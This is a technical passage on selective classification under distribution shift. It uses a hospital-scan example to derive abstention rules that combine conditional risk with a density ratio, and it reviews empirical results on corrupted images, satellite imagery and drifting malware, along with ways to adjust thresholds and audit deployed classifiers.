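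A short calculation gives the best rule when rejection also has a cost. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the densities of normal scans and outliers, and $\pi$ the share of outliers among the new scans. An error on a normal scan costs 1, accepting an outlier costs $L$, and rejecting any scan costs $c$. Weighting the two kinds of scan by how common they are at $x$, the model should predict when

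$$(1 - \pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\,r(x) + \pi\,p_{\text{out}}(x)\,L \;<\; c\,\big[(1 - \pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + \pi\,p_{\text{out}}(x)\big].$$

Dividing by $(1 - \pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and collecting terms gives

$$r(x) + \frac{\pi\,(L - c)}{1 - \pi}\,d(x) < c, \qquad d(x) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}.$$

The model should therefore threshold the conditional risk plus a multiple of the density ratio $d(x)$. If there is one outlier for every 20 normal scans, $L = 1$ and $c = 0.2$, the multiple is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04.

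| Scan | $r(x)$ | $d(x)$ | $r(x) + 0.04\,d(x)$ | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and typical | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.024 | predict |
| Ambiguous but typical | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.304 | abstain |
| Apparently clear but strange | 0.02 | 10 | 0.420 | abstain |
| Slightly doubtful, slightly strange | 0.15 | 2 | 0.230 | abstain |

Chow's rule without the second term would accept the last two scans.

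Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive a rule of the same form, but with $L$ in place of $L - c$ because they assume no penalty for rejecting an outlier. The rule reduces to Chow's rule if accepting outliers also carries no penalty, and depends only on the density ratio if errors on normal scans carry none. As Paplhám and colleagues note, the density ratio is the best score for detecting outliers whatever the prediction loss, so a perfect outlier detector can still predict errors poorly.

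Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, start from a required coverage of normal scans instead of a rejection cost. The model must accept at least a share $t$ of them. Subject to that, it minimises $(1 - \alpha)R + \alpha F$, where $R$ is the selective risk on normal scans, $F$ is the share of outliers it accepts, and $\alpha$ is the weight on outliers. If the model accepts more than the share $t$, it can reject some scans at random, which leaves $R$ unchanged and cannot raise $F$. So the best model can accept exactly the share $t$. With $g(x)$ as the selection function and averages over normal scans, the objective becomes

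$$\frac{1 - \alpha}{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[g(x)\,r(x)] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[g(x)\,d(x)] = \frac{1 - \alpha}{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\Big[g(x)\Big(r(x) + \frac{\alpha t}{1 - \alpha}\,d(x)\Big)\Big].$$

The model should accept the share $t$ of normal scans with the lowest value of the inner bracket. The share of outliers, $\pi$, does not appear, which Franc and colleagues consider an advantage because hospitals rarely know it. However, $\alpha$ weights the proportion of outliers accepted, not their number, so a hospital that cares about the number of patients harmed still needs $\pi$ to choose $\alpha$.

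### Why the softmax response can miss a new disease

The combined rule is Chow's rule with one extra label, "none of these", which the model can never predict. For $L = 1$, the expected loss of a prediction is the total uncertainty over this larger set of labels. We cannot compute this uncertainty from an ordinary softmax because its probabilities cover only the known labels.

Suppose the correct probabilities for a scan are 0.19 for "clear", 0.01 for "tumour" and 0.80 for a disease missing from the training data. A network that has perfectly learned the training distribution assigns no probability to the missing disease, so it gives "clear" a probability of 0.19/0.20 = 0.95. Its total uncertainty is 0.05, although "clear" is wrong with probability 0.81.

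In Narasimhan and colleagues' example, the known classes are all equally probable at every input. With two known classes, the softmax response is always 0.5, whether the probability of the new disease is 0 or 0.9, so no single threshold on it can help. They add that the best rule rejects when the softmax response is above a threshold, the opposite of the usual rule. That threshold differs for each input and depends on the probability of the new disease, so their result does not mean that the model should reject the scans it is most confident about.

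To use the combined rule, the hospital has to estimate $d(x)$. Franc and colleagues prove that no method using only normal data can learn a nearly optimal selection function for every possible distribution of outliers. The normal scans do not show where the outliers will be, and outliers in different places require different selection functions. A method that uses only normal data must therefore assume something about what outliers look like.

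Unlabelled scans from daily use help estimate the density ratio $d(x)$ because they include some outliers. If $m(x)$ is the density of these scans, then $m(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x) = 1 - \pi + \pi\,d(x)$. A second classifier, trained to tell these scans from the training scans, can estimate the left-hand side. With $\pi = 0.05$, a scan that is 1.4 times as common in daily use as in training has a density ratio of (1.4 − 0.95)/0.05 = 9. The hospital must also estimate $\pi$, which is possible only if the outlier distribution is not itself a mixture that includes the normal distribution.

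Xia and Bouganis combine the two kinds of evidence differently. In the version based on the softmax response, their uncertainty score is

$$\hat r(x)\,\big(1 + e^{-b\,(S(x) - a)}\big),$$

where $\hat r(x)$ is one minus the softmax response, $S(x)$ is a second score that tends to be lower for outliers, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that they set from normal data. With a threshold of 0.2, a strange scan with an estimated risk of 0.001 is rejected only if the second factor exceeds 200. In the sum, a large density ratio is enough even if the estimated risk is zero. Both later papers show that the product is not optimal in general, but the sum is best only if the estimates of $r(x)$ and $d(x)$ are good.

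### Does total uncertainty already cover unfamiliar scans?

Xia and Bouganis remark that a model does not have to distinguish errors from outliers, because it should reject both. Total uncertainty might therefore be enough by itself. Many functions fit the training data but disagree far from it. An ideal posterior predictive distribution averages over these functions, so it should become wide there and make the model abstain.

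Under some priors, a model's uncertainty grows with distance from the data it has observed. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives the example of a Gaussian process, which is a prior over functions. Its kernel specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. With the common RBF kernel, this covariance depends only on the distance between the inputs and falls towards zero as they move apart. If the prior variance is 1 and the model has observed the function exactly at one point, the variance at a distance $\Delta$ from that point is $1 - e^{-\Delta^2/l^2}$, where $l$ is a length that the modeller chooses. The variance is 0.22 at half this length, 0.63 at the full length and 0.98 at twice the length.

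Far from the data, the uncertainty returns to its value under the prior, so the model abstains there only if the prior is wide enough. For example, if the penalty for rejection is 2 in units of squared error and the noise is negligible, a model whose variance never exceeds 1 will never abstain.

The set of functions must also be rich enough. D'Angelo and Henning consider a model with only two candidate functions, which differ everywhere. Once the data show which is right, no epistemic uncertainty remains at any input, however unusual. If one of the two is correct everywhere, this confidence is justified, and the model should answer under covariate shift. But if the functions assign chest diagnoses, neither gives a correct label for a knee X-ray. A posterior over chest diagnoses describes uncertainty about the diagnosis, assuming the scan shows a chest. It accounts for outliers only if the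 model also includes the possibility that the scan shows something else.

Even with many parameters, a neural network's uncertainty may not reflect where its training data were. D'Angelo and Henning found this for common designs of infinitely wide networks, which become Gaussian processes and so permit exact calculation, and finite networks behaved similarly. The kernel of networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, helps to explain this. Without constant bias terms, the output of such a network at $10x$ is exactly ten times its output at $x$. Observing the function at $x$ therefore also determines it at $10x$, while under an RBF kernel the value at $10x$ could remain almost as uncertain as before. Other units, such as cosine ones, give kernels closer to the RBF kernel.

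A single softmax network can be even more confident far from its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, show that this almost always happens with ReLU networks. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear in each. A straight line away from the data eventually enters a region it never leaves, and from there the differences between the logits change at a constant rate. Suppose the logit for "tumour" exceeds the one for "clear" by $0.5 + 0.8s$ at distance $s$. The softmax response is then 0.79 at $s = 1$ and 0.9998 at $s = 10$, although the network has seen no data at either distance.

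Averaging the networks' predictions helps only if the networks disagree. Far enough from the training data, each of five networks gives one label a probability near 1. If three favour "tumour" and two favour "clear", the average for "tumour" is about 0.6 and the model can abstain. If all five favour "tumour", the average is also near 1. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that moving an image further from the training data cannot raise confidence arbitrarily, because pixel values have fixed limits. Confidence can still be far too high within those limits.

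D'Angelo and Henning also argue that good generalisation can conflict with high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. If the hospital builds into the model the assumption that brightness does not affect the diagnosis, the model can confidently label scans brighter than any in its training data. That is useful if a new scanner produces brighter images, but dangerous if the brightness comes from a metal implant that hides part of the lung.

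## How abstention performs under shift and what improves it

The optimal rules under shift require the hospital to know every relevant probability, but in practice it has only a confidence score from a model trained on old scans. Researchers have tested such scores on damaged images, slides from another hospital, and malware that changes from month to month.

### Damaged images and slides from another hospital

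Rabanser and Papernot tested selective classifiers on CIFAR-10C, which applies 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. They also used Camelyon17, a cancer detection dataset whose test slides come from a different hospital system than its training slides. On both datasets, selective accuracy fell further below the curve for a perfect ordering under shift, and on CIFAR-10C the gap grew with severity. They reported these results only as curves, without numbers, and concluded that abstention no longer isolates the easy inputs under shift.

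The gap between selective accuracy and the accuracy of a perfect ordering can grow under shift even when the score still ranks easier scans ahead of harder ones. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of one half of the scans and 15% of the other, and its score ranks the halves correctly. At a coverage of 0.5, the model keeps the easier half and its selective accuracy is 0.95. A perfect ordering reaches 1, so the gap is 0.05. If a shift raises the error rates to 20% and 40% and the ranking of the halves stays the same, the gap grows to 0.20.

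Their simplest test uses two interlocking crescents of points, one for each label, and moves, rotates or shears the test points after training. This puts some points with one label where the other label used to be. Rabanser and Papernot call this covariate shift, but it is concept shift, and no score learned from the original points can account for it.

### Satellite images with cloud, noise and blur

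In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) give more detail for satellite and aerial images. They took 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called features, and trained a simple linear classifier on each encoder's features for four datasets. They then added clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity.

On clean images, rejecting the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy. As the shift became more severe, the average gain shrank to zero. For a few encoders, the gain became slightly negative because the rejected predictions were right more often than the accepted ones.

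Part of this decline is arithmetic. If accuracy is $a$, dropping 10% of the predictions can raise it to at most $a/0.9$, a gain of $a/9$. When accuracy is 0.15, even a perfect uncertainty score raises it by less than two percentage points. Excess AURC also depends on accuracy, so the last column of this table shows it divided by $-a \ln a$, its value when predictions are rejected in random order.

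| Images | Mean accuracy | Largest possible gain from dropping 10% | Excess AURC | Approximate normalised AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.093 | 0.038 | 0.26 |
| Blur, severity 5 | 0.47 | 0.052 | 0.148 | 0.42 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.34 | 0.038 | 0.187 | 0.51 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.15 | 0.017 | 0.201 | 0.71 |

The last column is rough because it uses averages over encoders and datasets. It suggests that shift made the order worse, but still better than random on average.

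Heavy cloud hides the ground, so no score could separate right from wrong predictions well. With a fixed rejection cost, the best decision would be to reject nearly all of these images, but the models' overconfidence prevents this. At the highest cloud severity, the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 across encoders.

Lehmann and colleagues ranked the 16 encoders on clean images and under medium cloud, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The τ was 0.39 for accuracy but only 0.07 for calibration. Calibration on clean images is therefore almost no help in choosing the model that will be best calibrated after a shift of this kind.

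### Malware that changes over time

Herzog and colleagues studied real drift by training malware classifiers on about 68,000 Android apps from 2021 and evaluating them on new apps each month from July 2022 to December 2024. After each month, they updated the classifiers with the true labels of 400 apps. They compared sixteen combinations of classifier and confidence score.

All sixteen lost between 0.8 and 1.6 percentage points of F1 per month. The AUROC for detecting errors also declined for 13 of them, and for one score it fell from 0.62 in the first six months to 0.48 in the last six, slightly worse than random. F1 and AUROC do not always decline together. On a different dataset, with only 50 new labels a month, one classifier's F1 rose by 1.8 points per month while its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.46.

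Some scores were least reliable at high confidence. With a score based on distance from the average app of each class, the most confident 1% of predictions had an error rate of 16.8%, about twice the 8.1% expected from a random selection. The error rate stayed above the random level up to a coverage of about 35%, so a stricter threshold within that range would not have made the accepted predictions safe.

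For nine of the sixteen combinations, abstention lowered F1 on the accepted apps. The error rate on those apps may still have fallen, because F1 excludes harmless apps that the classifier labels correctly. Suppose a classifier finds 50 of the 100 malicious apps among 1,000 and raises 30 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.56 and its error rate is 8%. It then rejects 100 apps, of which 30 are correct detections, 30 are errors (half of them missed malware) and 40 are harmless apps it labelled correctly. On the remaining 900, the error rate falls to 5.6% and F1 falls to 0.44.

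On the same classifier's predictions, abstaining by softmax response lowered F1 by 13.3 points, while abstaining by a score based on the nearest training apps raised it by 4.1 points. Softmax response was nevertheless better at ranking errors. A security team that cares mainly about catching malware should assign a higher loss to missed threats and use a score that matches this loss, as in the disease example for Chow's rule.

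### Three ways in which shift can harm abstention

A shift can make inputs harder, make the model's confidence values wrong, or make its ranking of inputs by uncertainty less accurate. Suppose a hospital has three equally large groups of scans, and the model's total uncertainty for each group is correct before the shift. With a rejection cost of 0.2, the model accepts the first two groups. The table shows three possible sets of error rates after the shift.

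| Total uncertainty | Harder mix of scans | Wrong values, same order | Damaged order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

When a shift only makes the most uncertain group more common, every uncertainty value is still correct, so a hospital with a fixed rejection cost can keep its threshold. If the values are wrong but still rank the groups correctly, the model should accept only the least uncertain group, which it can do if the threshold on total uncertainty is lowered from 0.2 to 0.1.

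If the order is damaged, the model should accept only the middle group, for an average loss of 0.167 per scan. No threshold on total uncertainty can do this. The lowest average loss a threshold can achieve is 0.2, the same as rejecting every scan.

Wrong confidence values can misrank scans when clean and blurred scans are mixed, even if the ranking is correct within each kind. Suppose the model is right on 95% and 85% of two groups of clean scans and reports those values as its confidence. On two groups of blurred scans, it is right 60% and 40% of the time but reports 0.99 and 0.90. When the scans are mixed, the blurred group with a 40% error rate ranks above all the clean scans. Lehmann and colleagues measured each severity separately, so their results don't include this effect.

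### Reweighting old labelled scans

If only the mix of scans changes, the hospital can also use the weights $w(x) = p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$ that gave the new error rate to set a new threshold. This threshold has a guarantee if the hospital knows the weights exactly and they have a largest value $B$. The hospital keeps each old scan with probability $w(x)/B$. Since $p_{\text{old}}(x)\,w(x)/B$ is proportional to $p_{\text{new}}(x)$, the kept scans are a random sample from the new distribution, and the exact binomial bound applies to them as before.

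In the earlier example, the weights were 0.56 for a check-up and 5 for an emergency. From 900 old check-ups and 100 old emergencies, the hospital keeps about 100 of each. If the model accepts everything, the hospital needs about 1,500 labelled scans to end up with the 299 required for a 1% guarantee.

Using all the scans with their weights, for example in the betting bound, can waste less data. A common measure of the information in a weighted sample, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is 360 for these 1,000 scans.

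Reweighting depends on accurate weights. A hospital that thought emergencies made up 30% of the new scans, instead of 50%, would calculate an error rate of 7.4% instead of the true 11%. Reweighting also needs old examples of every kind of new image, so it can't be used for most of the artificial damage in the image experiments. Rabanser and Papernot recommend density-ratio weighting for shifted data but did not test it. Even with perfect weights, reweighting only helps to choose a threshold and doesn't change the order of the scans.

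### Does a distance or epistemic term help?

Heng and Soh tried to improve the order itself. They compare a new image with two sets of training images, those that the classifier labelled correctly and those it labelled wrongly. Let $u$ be the distance in feature space to the $k$th nearest image in the correct set, and $v$ the distance to the $k$th nearest in the wrong set. If the sets contain $N_c$ and $N_w$ images and there are $d$ features, the standard nearest-neighbour estimate of a density gives

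$$\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)} \approx \frac{N_w}{N_c}\left(\frac{v}{u}\right)^d.$$

The score $\log v - \log u$ ranks images in the same order as this ratio, which is the best order if the estimate is accurate. In practice, Heng and Soh average the log-distances over the $k$ nearest images in each set. Covariate shift changes the ratio only by a constant factor, so the old images still give a good estimate wherever they are dense. The estimate has little support far from all of them, and the proof requires unlimited data.

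They also tested the logit margin, the difference between the two largest logits, and added it to the distance score. The table gives normalised AURC, where lower is better. CLIP matches images with text, and EVA is an ordinary image classifier. Their columns average over ordinary ImageNet photographs and mixtures of these with shifted images, such as sketches. The last column shows results for a language model on product reviews.

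| Score | CLIP | EVA | Shifted reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.387 | 0.264 | 0.401 |
| Distance to nearest training images or reviews | 0.474 | 0.282 | 0.711 |
| $\log v - \log u$ | 0.225 | 0.188 | 0.412 |
| Logit margin | 0.200 | 0.172 | 0.410 |
| Margin plus $\log v - \log u$ | 0.163 | 0.166 | 0.394 |

Plain distance did worse than the softmax response on average, although it did better for EVA on the sketch test set (0.265 against 0.319). An input can be far from the training data and still be easy to label. Comparing its distances to correctly and incorrectly classified examples avoids treating every unfamiliar input as a likely error.

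The logit margin alone accounts for most of the improvement on images. For CLIP, replacing the softmax response with the margin lowered normalised AURC from 0.542 to 0.246 on ordinary photographs, so the softmax response already ranked inputs poorly before any shift. At a low temperature, the softmax response orders inputs almost entirely by this margin, but Heng and Soh tested it only at a temperature of 1. Tuning the temperature might therefore have achieved much of the same gain.

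Adding the difference of distances to the margin lowered normalised AURC by a further 18% for CLIP and about 4% in the other two columns. The reduction for CLIP was 24% on ordinary photographs, so the extra term seems to help generally, not especially under shift. The term also needs labelled examples. It gave almost no improvement over the margin with 0.1% of ImageNet's training images, but lowered normalised AURC from 0.246 to 0.229 with 1%.

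Other tests of distance gave negative results. *ShiftGuard* also combined its feature distance with softmax response and entropy in a logistic regression. This lowered the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.924 without distance to 0.881. With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% error limit, coverage was 80.6%, compared with 84.8% for entropy alone. The regression could have given the distance no weight, but it was fitted on data with only 76 errors. The images were also unshifted, so the test does not cover the shifted data that distance scores are intended for.

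The malware results cover real drift, and in them the softmax response did better than two distance-based scores, as measured by excess AURC (lower is better). With the same predictions, the excess AURC was 0.070 for the softmax response and 0.082 for distance from the class averages. For another classifier, it was 0.054 for the softmax response and 0.071 for the score based on the nearest training apps. These distance scores replaced the softmax response, though, and combining the two might have worked better.

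In theory, adding a distance term to the total uncertainty from a good posterior counts epistemic uncertainty twice, because the total already includes it. The extra term can help when the model's total uncertainty misses some epistemic uncertainty, as when a single network is confident far from its training data.

Lehmann and colleagues replaced the linear classifier on top of each encoder with a Gaussian process, which is one way to add the missing part of total uncertainty. Under heavy cloud, this roughly halved overconfidence at similar accuracy, but on clean images it tripled the calibration error, from about 0.036 to 0.108. Better calibration under cloud would help a hospital with a fixed rejection cost, but it does not show that the ranking of cases by uncertainty improved.

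The ensembles, each made of five linear classifiers on the same encoder, helped less. They only partly reduced calibration error at medium cloud severity. For one encoder, the ensemble lowered the error by 0.026 at severity 3 but raised it by 0.027 at severity 5. Because the five classifiers receive identical features, they are likely to make the same mistake if a cloudy field has features typical of a lake.

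Ensembles of separately trained networks may do better. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia and colleagues found that some methods that average over models gave strong results under shift, while calibration after training fell short. Lehmann and colleagues confirmed the shortfall of calibration after training for encoders trained on satellite images. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images barely changed the calibration error at medium cloud severity, which was 0.403 with scaling and 0.400 without it.

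### Learning from errors on other kinds of data

The hospital can train a second model, on data that includes some shifted scans, to predict the first model's errors. Kamath, Jia and Liang tested this approach in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020). They trained a question-answering model on one dataset and evaluated it on mixtures of that dataset and others. When 80% of its answers had to be right, the model could answer 48% of the questions using a threshold on its own probabilities, and 56% using an error predictor.

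The error predictor was trained on examples from a different source than the shifted test questions, so the method assumes that errors on one unfamiliar kind of data resemble errors on another. For example, a hospital could train the predictor on scans from three other hospitals and hope that it works at a fourth. It should check this by leaving each hospital out of training in turn and testing the predictor on that hospital's scans.

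In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to predict whether they could answer a question. The predictions generalised to some extent to new tasks, but they were poorly calibrated there. A poorly calibrated predictor can still improve the ranking of inputs for rejection, but setting the threshold requires labels from the new task.

### Resetting the threshold as labels arrive

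If the true diagnoses arrive some time after the predictions, the hospital can keep adjusting its confidence threshold $\tau$. For the $t$th accepted scan, let $e_t$ be 1 if the label was wrong and 0 if it was right. With an error limit $r^*$ and a small step size $\eta$, the update is

$$\tau_{t+1} = \tau_t + \eta\,(e_t - r^*).$$

With $r^* = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.01$, an error raises the threshold by 0.0095 and a right answer lowers it by 0.0005. Nineteen right answers therefore cancel one error. Adding up all the updates gives

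$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t = r^* + \frac{\tau_{T+1} - \tau_1}{\eta T}.$$

Confidence never exceeds 1, so once the threshold is above 1, the model accepts nothing and the threshold cannot rise much further. If the threshold started at 0 or above, the average error rate is at most $r^* + (1 + \eta)/(\eta T)$. After 10,000 labels, this bound is about 6%. It holds however the scans change over time.

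Adjusting the threshold as labels arrive still gives patients only weak protection. The average error rate can hide a bad month after several good years, and delayed labels let more errors through before the threshold moves. If the uncertainty ranking is damaged, raising the threshold may not lower the error rate until the model rejects every scan. The model then accepts no scans that could supply new labels, so the hospital has to intervene.

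Each month, Herzog and colleagues reset their thresholds without labels, choosing the threshold that would have rejected an average of 400 apps per month over the previous six months. This target corresponded to 11.7% of new apps on average, but the share actually rejected was between 8.9% and 23.6%, depending on the score. A frozen threshold missed the target by more. Resetting a threshold this way controls the analysts' workload but not the error rate.

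### Monitoring a deployed system

The hospital can track coverage without labels. Suppose the model normally accepts 80% of scans but accepts only 70% of this month's 1,000. For 1,000 independent scans, the standard deviation of the acceptance rate is about 1.3 percentage points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The drop shows that the distribution of scores has changed. It could mean that more difficult scans are arriving and the model is rightly rejecting them, or that a harmless change in brightness has lowered its confidence.

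A selective classifier can become less reliable even when its coverage stays stable. In the malware study, one classifier's rejection rate relative to its target showed almost no trend over 30 months. During that time, its F1 fell by 1.2 points a month and its AUROC for detecting errors fell from 0.72 to 0.65.

The satellite results suggest that how well coverage warns of shift depends on the model. At the highest cloud severity, two encoders had a calibration error of about 0.7. If their accuracy was near the average of 0.15, their mean confidence was about 0.85, almost the same as on clean images. Coverage might then hardly change while most predictions became wrong. For the encoder with a calibration error of 0.32, mean confidence would have fallen to about 0.47, and checking coverage would have caught the shift.

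Rabanser and Papernot recommend statistical tests that compare the features of old and new scans, because these can detect changes that leave coverage the same. But the tests may also flag changes that do not affect the labels, and they miss concept shift when the inputs look the same as before. For example, if a new contrast dye causes shadows just as tumours become rarer, the share of scans with shadows may not change. Features, scores and coverage then look normal while many "tumour" labels are wrong.

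Confident errors are never among the rejected scans, so doctors' diagnoses of those scans can't reveal them. To detect them, the hospital also has to send a random sample of accepted scans to a doctor for true labels.

Suppose a hospital audits 300 accepted scans a month and investigates if it finds at least 7 errors. If the true error rate is 1%, the audit raises a false alarm in about 3% of months, which gives about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm over a year. If the rate has risen to 3%, the audit has an 80% chance of detecting the rise in any given month. Raising the threshold to 8 errors lowers the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 13%, but it also lowers the monthly chance of detecting the rise to 68%.

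The same audit can help the hospital choose a repair. If errors have become more common at every level of confidence but are still rarest among the most confident predictions, the hospital can raise its threshold. If the most confident predictions are wrong as often as the others, it needs a different score or a retrained model. This comparison needs more labels than the alarm does. With 100 audited scans in each third of the confidence range, a difference between 9 errors and 4 could easily be due to chance, so the hospital would have to combine several months of audits before concluding that the score ranks predictions worse than it did.
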